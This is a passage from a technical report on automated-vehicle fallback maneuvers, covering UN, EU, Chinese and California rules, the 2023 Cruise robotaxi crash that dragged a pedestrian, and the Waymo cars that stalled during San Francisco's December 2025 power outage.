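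A straight stop requires the least of the car, but it can take the car out of its lane on a bend or cause a rear-end crash on a straight road. In an earlier study, several members of Brettin's team simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied the braking rate and the reaction time of the driver behind, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe. If both cars brake equally hard, they avoid a crash only if the gap between them is at least the distance the second car covers before its driver reacts. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is about 21 m.

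Brettin and colleagues argue that braking without analyzing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk maneuver, even if the car happens to end up in a minimal risk condition. The standards are inconsistent on this. ISO 23793 includes the straight stop among its minimal risk maneuvers, but SAE gives stopping in the lane as an example of a "failure mitigation strategy", which it distinguishes from achieving a minimal risk condition.

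Regulation 157 requires the car to stop in the area that offers the "greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances". This is stricter than SAE's definition, but the circumstances include the car's own failures. The car might stop on the hard shoulder, in the slowest lane or in its current lane. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h has to be able to change lanes during the maneuver.

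The conditions for such a lane change are looser than usual. In an ordinary lane change, the car may not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.0 m/s². During a minimal risk maneuver, the target limit is 3.7 m/s². If the maneuver takes the car toward the shoulder or a slower lane, the required gap also shrinks from 1 second of travel to half a second. The regulation allows a little more risk to other drivers during the maneuver so that the car can reach a better place to stop.

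The rules also account for the limits of the car's sensors. If the car detects no vehicle approaching in the next lane, it must assume that one is at the edge of its rear sensor range and traveling 30 km/h above the speed limit, capped at 160 km/h. A car with a short sensor range may therefore have to stay in its lane even when the next one is empty.

China also requires Level 3 cars to be able to change lanes during the maneuver, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The requirement is in the mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, which was published on July 30, 2026, and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

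Stopping at once can be safer than continuing to a better place. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a crash.

### The UN's general regulation

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on certain roads, with a driver in the seat. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of a global technical regulation and a vehicle approval regulation provisionally numbered 185. The Secretary-General received the approval regulation on July 28, according to a United Nations notice (2026). It becomes final unless member countries block it within six months of the notice, so it was not yet final in early December.

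The new rules replace "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", which is closer to SAE's "reduce". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, negotiators also proposed a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s², the same as in Regulation 157, in a table of the technical regulation.

The rules specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or what state it should end in. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed guidance on the end state, which describes a car that has stopped completely and applied its parking brake, perhaps with its hazard lights on. The car could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space, and these places differ greatly in risk.

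The lack of detail is partly deliberate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This allows a delivery van and a highway truck to have different fallbacks, but it also means regulators need good data on how the stops turn out.

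SAE identified a gap in those data in April 2026. Under the draft, a manufacturer has to report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. According to SAE's proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the draft did not require a report when a car reached that condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. Without such reports, regulators could not learn how dangerous the fallback is when it works as designed. The draft also did not define an unsafe place to stop.

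### Who may end the stop

Regulators have written much less about what happens after the car has stopped. Under EU law, a fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition once the system's self-checks, or an operator on board or at a remote center, confirm that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to interact with the system before driving resumes. Under Regulation 157, the car may not move off without manual input, and the driver has to restart the car before using the automated system again.

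The difference partly reflects the vehicles, because Regulation 157 assumes a driver in the seat and the EU rule covers cars that may have none. But a self-check works better for some causes of a stop than for others. It can detect that a radio connection has returned, but if the car stopped because its software misread the road, a check by the same software may find nothing wrong. Human approval has a related weakness because, as Kröger and Brettin point out, the remote operator relies mainly on the stopped car's own sensors for information.

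Countries divide the work between car and operator differently. In Germany, the car proposes maneuvers for returning to traffic, and the operator checks them and accepts one. If the car requests an alternative, the operator must suggest one. In Switzerland, if the system cannot get a stopped car moving again by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking and limits such systems to 30 km/h. A parking car must go directly to a minimal risk condition if it recognizes misuse or damage to itself. It may leave that condition if a driver switches to manual mode and drives it away. If it only appears to have left its ODD because of a brief positioning error, it can continue without a minimal risk maneuver.

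Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules in the EU, Germany, Switzerland or the United States for how a stopped car returns to normal driving or gets to a repair shop. They also found no information in the rules on how to remove the car if the cause of the stop persists. The rules do not cover partial failures either, such as the loss of a backup power supply in a car that can otherwise drive.

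In such cases, the operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or let it "limp" to a better place at reduced performance. When a car has stopped in a motorway lane, the operator has a strong reason to move it. But the connection could drop on the way, a damaged car could swerve into a faster lane, and the movement could confuse drivers who expect the car to stay still. On a hard shoulder, the operator may leave even a fully working car in place, because merging into fast traffic would be riskier.

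Kröger and Brettin explored these decisions in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. For five of the reasons on their list, the group drew trees of yes/no questions, such as whether a backup system still works. In most cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or its own design limits. Many branches ended with a temporary return to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective system. The trees contain no probabilities, so they don't show how often each outcome would occur.

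Kröger and Brettin conclude that an operator may have to choose between leaving the car where it is and moving it when both carry an unacceptable risk. They suggest avoiding this dilemma by restricting the ODD to places where the car can stop at an acceptable risk, even if it can drive elsewhere. A highway system might then have to avoid long tunnels without a shoulder. For fleets, it also matters whether several cars have space to stop. Robotaxis that stopped in traffic blocked roads in 2025 and 2026.

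### Limiting remote driving by the stops a car can still make

Remote operators also help cars that have not stopped. In remote assistance, the operator gives advice, such as a route around an obstacle, and the automated system keeps driving. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes over the radio link. Companies often present both as ways to extend the ODD.

Brettin and colleagues illustrate a problem with this using a car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD. The car calls an operator, who starts guiding it through, but the connection fails halfway. The operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system wasn't designed to work there, so it may be unable to perform a minimal risk maneuver. The car could hit a worker, or brake hard and cause a rear-end crash.

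A May 2026 proposal would give remote operation its own operational design domain (ODD). An operator could guide or drive a car only where the car can still perform a minimal risk maneuver without the connection. In the proposal's example, the automated system can drive on a highway at up to 80 km/h in dry weather. In rain, an operator may take over because the car can still stop itself with acceptable risk. In snow it cannot, so remote operation is not allowed either.

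Other researchers have tried to make the connection safer, for example by planning routes with good network coverage or by keeping a corridor ahead of the car clear for braking. Brettin and colleagues consider a fully reliable connection practically impossible because it depends on cell towers and network traffic outside the manufacturer's control. They propose that the car make a planned stop when it loses the connection, so that developers could concentrate their strictest safety requirements on equipment in the car.

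The proposal would use a separate system just for stopping, whereas ISO 23793-1 treats the maneuver as a function of the automated driving system. A separate system could be simpler because it does not have to complete a trip. But it would still have to understand the construction site well enough to stop there safely, which is part of what the main system could not do. Brettin and colleagues, who have not built or tested such a system, acknowledge that it would amount to Level 4 automation, since no driver could take over from it.

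## The Cruise crash of October 2023: a fallback maneuver that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. A fraction of a second later, it moved again to pull out of traffic and reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet under the car. She survived with severe injuries.

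Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined them into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He recommends assuming that both reports present the facts as favorably to Cruise as possible. Neither report assesses the company's safety engineering.

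### From the crosswalk to the final stop

Times in the table count from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | 5.5 mph | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead of the robotaxi, against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 s | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and walks in front of a Nissan in the next lane |
| −2.9 s | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
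| −0.78 s | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | 19.1 mph | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | 18.6 mph | The robotaxi hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | 0 mph | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | rising to 7.7 mph | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 s | falling | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
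| 8.8 s | 0 mph | It comes to rest with its left rear tire on her legs |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but she then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path. The software was tracking both her and the Nissan, and about two seconds before they collided, their predicted paths were already consistent with a collision. However, the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route, not with each other, so the robotaxi did not slow down.

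In a blog post, Cruise wrote that the robotaxi "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent's calculations make that less clear. To avoid her completely, the robotaxi had to start braking by the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. A system that reacted only to her landing would have had to brake instantly. Braking when the Nissan hit her would have given the robotaxi about two more seconds. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since Exponent puts the typical reaction time to an unexpected hazard at night at 2 to 3 seconds.

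### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software stopped tracking the pedestrian continuously soon after the Nissan hit her, and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The car still braked because the software detected something in the space ahead. After a collision, the software also treated any object as a possible person unless it was a vehicle or something similarly large. Exponent therefore concluded that the failure to classify her did not affect what the car did next. The software's error about her position was more important.

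The software chose its response to a collision partly based on where on the car the impact occurred, which it inferred from the object's tracked position just before contact. At such close range, the car's body blocked most of the pedestrian from the view of its lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Only one raised leg was visible, bent toward the next lane. This made the track inaccurate, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

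A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, and the car would have stayed where it was. The side impact triggered a milder response called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, so it did not need to move. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location as a place to stop.

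The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible in the left side camera from the collision until the final stop. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that the software's training data had no images of legs sticking out from under the car.

The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion and made the left front wheel spin, and the left rear wheel's rotation also stopped matching that of the other wheels. Once the mismatch was large enough, the software registered a malfunction, put the car into a "degraded state" (Cruise's term for reduced driving ability after a failure), and stopped it. Exponent describes this response as an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to halt, which Koopman considers more consistent with a gradual stop. Without this response,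 the car might have driven up to 100 feet farther to find a place to stop.

### The causal chain

Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault contributed to the crash. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies. The causal chain in ISO 21448 fits the car's second movement well. The triggering condition was a person low on the ground, right in front of the car. It exposed a performance insufficiency, because the software could not locate her, and what looks like an insufficiency of specification, because the rules allowed the car to move by itself after a side impact with a possible person.

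The hazardous behavior was driving off without having located the pedestrian. The same behavior might have been harmless after a scrape with an empty scooter, but here it caused further injury. Nobody could prevent it, because the car had no driver and the remote assistance staff in Arizona could give the car guidance but could not steer it. The car was already moving when they connected.

The map error is harder to classify, since a wrong label in a database resembles an ordinary defect. By Exponent's account, the car would apparently have remained stopped if either the impact location or the map had been correct. In ISO's terms, this makes the wrong impact location a multiple-point insufficiency. Koopman argues that such a system has to tolerate map errors because they are inevitable.

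In the Williston crash, no fallback could help because nothing detected the truck. The Cruise car detected that it had hit something and began its fallback almost immediately. But it had lost track of the pedestrian, which hampered its driving and also caused the fallback to use the wrong location for the pedestrian.

### Cruise's defense and the recall

Cruise emphasized, correctly, that a hit-and-run driver had started the sequence. During Cruise's first analysis of the crash, staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The chief executive reportedly described it as an extremely rare "edge case". Engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but the chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it.

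Koopman replies that the Nissan's driver had no part in the second movement, and that robotaxis have to respond reasonably to other people's mistakes. He considers it quite foreseeable that a collision could throw a pedestrian into another lane. In a similar case in Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo robotaxi in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

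He also rejects rarity as a defense, because severe crashes are rare for human drivers too. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, or 1 to 10 times per 100 million miles, from a single flaw. US roads had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026). Deaths and risks of serious injury are different measures, but the comparison suggests that the flaw was not negligible. Robotaxis have covered about 200 million miles in total, according to the same article. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet with this flaw would have had 2 to 20 such collisions over that distance.

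Cruise spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to produce the estimate. Before the crash, the scenario apparently belonged to Area 3 in ISO's scheme, and Cruise discovered it only when someone was seriously injured.

Cruise did not point out the dragging when it first briefed federal and state regulators, and California suspended its driverless permits on October 24. Two days later, the company paused its driverless fleet nationwide. In November it recalled the collision detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems and issued an update that would have kept the car stationary after the October crash. Cruise reported the old software as a safety defect affecting every unit, although Exponent found nothing broken. In the Williston case, by contrast, NHTSA had closed its investigation without identifying a defect.

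The recall covered only what the car did after a collision, not the prediction software's tendency to speed up toward a person in a crosswalk. NHTSA had opened its investigation to determine more broadly whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which were collisions. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations.

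### Waiting for a human

Koopman calls the minimal risk condition "at best, a relative statement", as SAE's definition implies. Moving was the most dangerous thing the stopped car could do to the pedestrian. He argues that before a car moves, it should know the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it. Cruise's software moved the car because it had no record of a person in the way. Under Koopman's rule, the car would have stayed still until the system knew where the person it had just hit was.

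He also recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact. One operator described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. The car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, and a slightly longer pause would have given the staff a chance to keep it still.

Waiting would leave the car blocking a lane after every minor bump until someone responded. Koopman suspects that public anger over stranded robotaxis may have led Cruise to choose the immediate pull-over. Exponent's unredacted text gives no reason for the choice beyond reaching a minimal risk condition.

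Remote staff can also misjudge a crash. Cruise's incident team first rated this one as minor, based on information from the remote assistance contractors, and took about two hours to upgrade it. Confirmation from a remote operator therefore helps only if the operator has a clear view of the scene and instructions to keep the car still when in doubt. Koopman goes further and recommends keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology is immature, since that person could have shut the system down and called for help.

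European rules written before the crash might not have prevented the second movement. The original text of the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires a car to stop after an accident and aim to perform a minimal risk maneuver. It requires confirmation by self-checks or an operator only after that, before the car resumes normal operation. Cruise's pull-over was itself the minimal risk maneuver, so the confirmation requirement would not yet have applied.

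### Can a fallback rely on the perception that failed?

The danger of sharing perception between driving and fallback can be expressed as a conditional probability. Let $A$ be a perception error that makes a fallback necessary, and $B$ an error in the fallback. The probability that both occur is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $A$ happens once per million miles and that the fallback goes wrong in one of every thousand ordinary uses. If the two errors are independent, they coincide once per billion miles. But if the error behind $A$ also makes the fallback go wrong half the time, they coincide once per 2 million miles, which is 500 times as often. Tests of the fallback after ordinary collisions would not reveal this, because in most of them the software would have the other party's location right.

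A complete ban on sharing would be hard to follow. Any car that changes lanes or pulls over has to perceive its surroundings, and many fallbacks begin for reasons that leave perception intact, such as a lost radio connection. A second perception system would be expensive and might have the same blind spots. On the Cruise car, a second system using the same lidar would also have had a view of only a raised leg.

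A car could instead choose its fallback according to what it can still perceive reliably. After a collision with something the software cannot identify or locate, staying stopped doesn't depend on perception, which may have failed, whereas pulling over requires the car to perceive the road accurately. Cruise's update moved in this direction for people low on the ground in front of the car. A developer would still have to define exceptions, because staying stopped is not always safe, for example on a railway crossing.

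The same problem can arise when a car hits an object rather than a pedestrian. According to Issues in Science and Technology, eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo robotaxi hit a metal barrier while turning and tried to pull over. The barrier had hooked onto the car, which pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles.

Another option is to run several driving systems in parallel and switch between them. *The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes such an architecture to handle functional insufficiencies. In tests where one system detected an object late, a version with two systems was safer than a competing two-system design. However, the architecture still needs a sufficiently capable fallback, which it switches to as late and as rarely as possible. Its benefit also depends on how differently the systems fail.

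A simpler form of independence is to check the fallback against evidence from outside the main perception system. The wheel-speed comparison that stopped the Cruise car did this. It was a functional safety monitor, designed to detect malfunctions, and it worked without perceiving the road. It could respond only after the dragging had begun, but a contact sensor could act before the car moves.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, has a system of this kind, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). It runs in parallel with the driving software, detects impacts and notifies remote staff. In May 2025, a person on an e-scooter ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox found that its software could lose track of a person lying next to the car when it was stopped or moving very slowly,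 and recalled 270 vehicles to fix this. A system that only notifies staff may not keep the car from moving before they respond.

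## Robotaxis that stopped and blocked the road, 2025–2026

The Cruise robotaxi injured a pedestrian by moving again after it had stopped. On December 20, 2025, Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco caused the opposite problem by stopping as designed and staying where they were. A substation fire had cut power to about a third of the city, including many traffic lights. Some of the stopped cars blocked buses, fire crews and an ambulance.

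### Why the cars waited

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company added this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked well in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on December 20.

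Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first traffic signals went dark around noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and the remote staff fell behind. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

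Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and, by the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. The figure counts stops, about two per car, though some later accounts, including one from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), reported it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for a confirmation.

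Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. In ISO's terms, it resembles an insufficiency of specification. The confirmation rule relied on staff answering promptly, and a widespread outage was the triggering condition. The hazard appears only when many cars request help at once, so an engineer who tested one car at an intersection with dark traffic signals would see a short pause and a safe crossing, and would probably put the scenario in Area 1, among those the system handles safely.

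It is debatable whether a car waiting in an intersection has reached a minimal risk condition. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4. He has pushed for four years to add a "floor" to SAE's definition, a minimum standard that a stop would have to meet.

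### Harm to people outside the car

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

The fire department recorded three cases in which Waymo cars hindered its work:

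- At about 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and firefighters had to take time to move it.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car fully blocked a street near a working fire. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

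The first case happened well before the surge in requests that Waymo described, so the backlog cannot explain everything that went wrong.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests for remote assistance had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the event that stopped the cars slowed down the people who could have cleared them.

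SFMTA cautions that the effects of the cars and the outage are hard to separate. It also believes many incidents went unrecorded because staff put their core duties ahead of paperwork.

These stops moved risk from the people in and near the car to others, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance. SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition covers only crash risk, so it excludes harm to that patient, though BSI's broader definition could include the delay. Clearing the road also fell to public services. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, said at a hearing in March that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance", The Voice of San Francisco reported.

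### How often, where and for how long

The public has a rough figure for how often cars stopped on December 20, but little information on where they stopped or for how long, which are the other two of Gyllenhammar and colleagues' three measures of a stop. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Since each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total. This total does not show how much of that time they were in the way of emergency vehicles.

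The time a stop lasts also depends on how many other cars have stopped. Suppose $N$ cars stop at once and $c$ remote workers each need $s$ minutes per car. The last car waits about

$$T = \frac{N s}{c}$$

minutes until someone has dealt with it. With 1,000 cars, 50 workers and 3 minutes per car, that is 60 minutes. The average car waits about half an hour.

On an ordinary day, the same 50 workers would seem more than enough. If each of the 1,000 cars independently requested help once every ten hours, the resulting 100 requests an hour would keep only five workers busy. A company that based its staffing on such days would greatly underestimate how many workers it needs in an outage.

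These numbers are invented, but they are close to the scale of Waymo's operation. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's representatives told the March hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 70 were on duty and helping only cars in San Francisco, the last of 1,000 cars would wait about 43 minutes.

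When cars stop together, the total time they spend blocking the road grows faster than the number of cars. With 50 workers, 100 cars stand still for a combined 7.5 hours and 1,000 cars for 525 hours, so ten times as many cars cause 70 times as much obstruction. An estimate that treats each stop as a separate event with a fixed duration leaves out this effect.

In a power cut, a car may also need help again at the next dark signal. Fifty workers at 3 minutes per request can handle 1,000 requests an hour, or one for each of 1,000 cars. If each car drives for 10 minutes before it needs help again, it spends the other 50 minutes of each hour waiting. Taking cars off the road shortens the queue for the rest, which is a reason to suspend service early. Waymo told the hearing that it had not paused service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely.

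The wait could also be longer than the formula's estimate. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free the cars in a particular order. Remote workers may also make more mistakes than usual. Kröger and Brettin, writing about privately owned cars, expect errors to increase when a sudden heavy workload follows a long period with little to do.

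Waymo's remedies mainly reduce the number of requests for help. An alert now warns the company when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, and staff can mark a region as having a blackout. Cars in that region then no longer need to ask for help at dark signals, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). These measures address only dark signals. After an earthquake that damaged both roads and phone networks, cars might have many other reasons to ask for help and no connection to do so.

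### Cars that cannot follow a firefighter's directions

A person standing next to a stopped car can often see where it should go. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that cars should be able to recognize who has authority on the road and follow that person's gestures and spoken instructions. They base this on 11 publicly documented cases, which they sort by whether the failure was in perception, planning, control or a combination.

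Five of the cases come from one 2024 hearing of a California Assembly committee. The others come from news reports, the SFMTA and a filing by San Francisco against Cruise's expansion. In one case in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood and could not clear the road. In another, several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi in Austin obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to a mass shooting.

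These cases show that the December outage was not the first time a group of robotaxis had stopped together. They are weaker evidence about causes, because Tandon and colleagues worked from public accounts, without the cars' internal records, and partly inferred how to divide the cases among perception, planning and control. The list also mixes different problems, including one entry about a delivery robot and others about cars that moved when they should not have, such as the Cruise crash and a car that drove away from police. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and attribute this to inconsistent reporting by companies and public agencies.

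The proposal would help most in situations like the fire department's. Firefighters first try to direct a robotaxi with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive the car away. A car that followed the hand signals would make the other steps unnecessary. The proposal would have helped less at the many dark intersections where there may have been no officer to direct traffic.

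Gesture recognition is promising but unproven in emergencies. One system that Tandon and colleagues describe recognized traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. Its developers tested it under controlled conditions with a standard set of gestures, and it is unclear how well it would work in smoke or when something hides part of the person. The car also has to determine whether the person waving has any authority, since otherwise anyone could send it into an intersection. Tandon and colleagues recommend that the software estimate its confidence in both the gesture and the person's authority, and check that an instruction is safe and lawful before following it.

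### What regulators did

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) described cars that blocked ambulances, drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. Morrison called these failures a "functional insufficiency", the central term of ISO 21448, and denied that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The term fits a car that does not recognize a flare better than it fits the December outage, when the cars generally recognized the dark signals and the main problem was a shortage of people to answer the cars.

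Morrison asked developers to focus on the problem and planned meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. He also mentioned the agency's enforcement powers, but the demand specified no penalties, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

A few weeks earlier, after robotaxis blocked first responders, Texas adopted rules that require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). San Francisco has asked California to require similar plans, which companies would test in exercises with local agencies and update as their fleets grow.

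California already has a law, Assembly Bill 1777, that lets police cite the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The law also covers electronic orders to keep robotaxis out of an emergency area (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*).

A second California law, Senate Bill 1246, is aimed more directly at cars that stay stopped. It became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect on July 1, 2028. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), a company must maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. When a fleetwide failure may impede emergency response, the company must immediately tell local authorities where its cars are. It must also send technicians, where appropriate, to cars it cannot recover remotely.

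An earlier draft would have required at least one remote worker for every three passenger cars and a technician at the scene within 10 minutes, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. At that ratio, the last of the 1,000 cars in the example would wait about 9 minutes instead of an hour. The summary of the final law contains neither number and leaves the state's motor vehicle department to set reasonable response times for technicians. More communications capacity alone would not shorten the queue if too few people were answering.

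The final law also allows fines of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The incident in which an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late would probably have qualified. But a patient can die after a much shorter delay, and a company could avoid this fine by clearing each car within 30 minutes, no matter how many it had on the road.

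### The case for stopping

Tandon and colleagues accept that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash, and the Cruise crash shows the danger of a car moving without correctly detecting who is nearby. Waymo said at the March hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. That figure does not isolate the effect of stopping and leaves out harm from delayed ambulances, but it is a reason not to discard the company's caution entirely.

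Regulators also act when robotaxis keep driving where they should stop. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

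Better information can sometimes let a car stop less often without much more risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's software mistakes one in 10,000 working traffic lights for a dark one, and that on a normal day one light in 10,000 really is dark. About half of its "dark" readings are then wrong, which justifies the delay of a human check. If half the lights in an area have lost power, only about one "dark" reading in 10,000 is wrong, and the check adds little. This supports Waymo's decision to let cars skip the check in a marked blackout area. The check becomes useful again as power returns, so the company has to keep its outage map up to date.

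## Applying the standard to cars driven by vision-language-action models

After the Cruise crash, engineers could establish when the software last classified the pedestrian correctly, because it labeled and tracked each object separately. A car driven by an end-to-end vision-language-action (VLA) model may not produce these labels. The roads, the hazards and ISO 21448 stay the same, but engineers lose the component whose mistakes they would normally specify and count.

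### SMIRK: a detector with an error rate

In a much simpler system, a separate detector has made it possible to write a complete safety case for the machine-learning part. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents that case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that do not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake for a cone.

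Because the pedestrian detector is a separate component, the engineers could give it numerical limits. It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 meters and produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 meters. In a test on about 209,000 new images, the pedestrian detector alone missed only 0.18% of nearby pedestrians but produced 2.1 false detections per 1,000 images, about twice the limit. Adding the anomaly detector reduced false detections to 0.15 per 1,000 and raised the miss rate to 3.2%. Both figures were within the limits, and the engineers knew how many extra misses they had accepted to reduce false detections.

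They also tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK braked every time and avoided all but two collisions.

The safety case was feasible because the operational design domain (ODD) is tiny. SMIRK drives at up to 70 km/h on rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case needed 34 documents, datasets and other items. SMIRK is not designed to recognize someone sitting or lying on the road, so a victim like the one in the Cruise crash would be outside its specification. The only objects to ignore in the test images were simple shapes, such as cubes and pyramids. Borg and colleagues say this reliance on synthetic data particularly weakens the evidence about false alarms.

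### Working backward from the path

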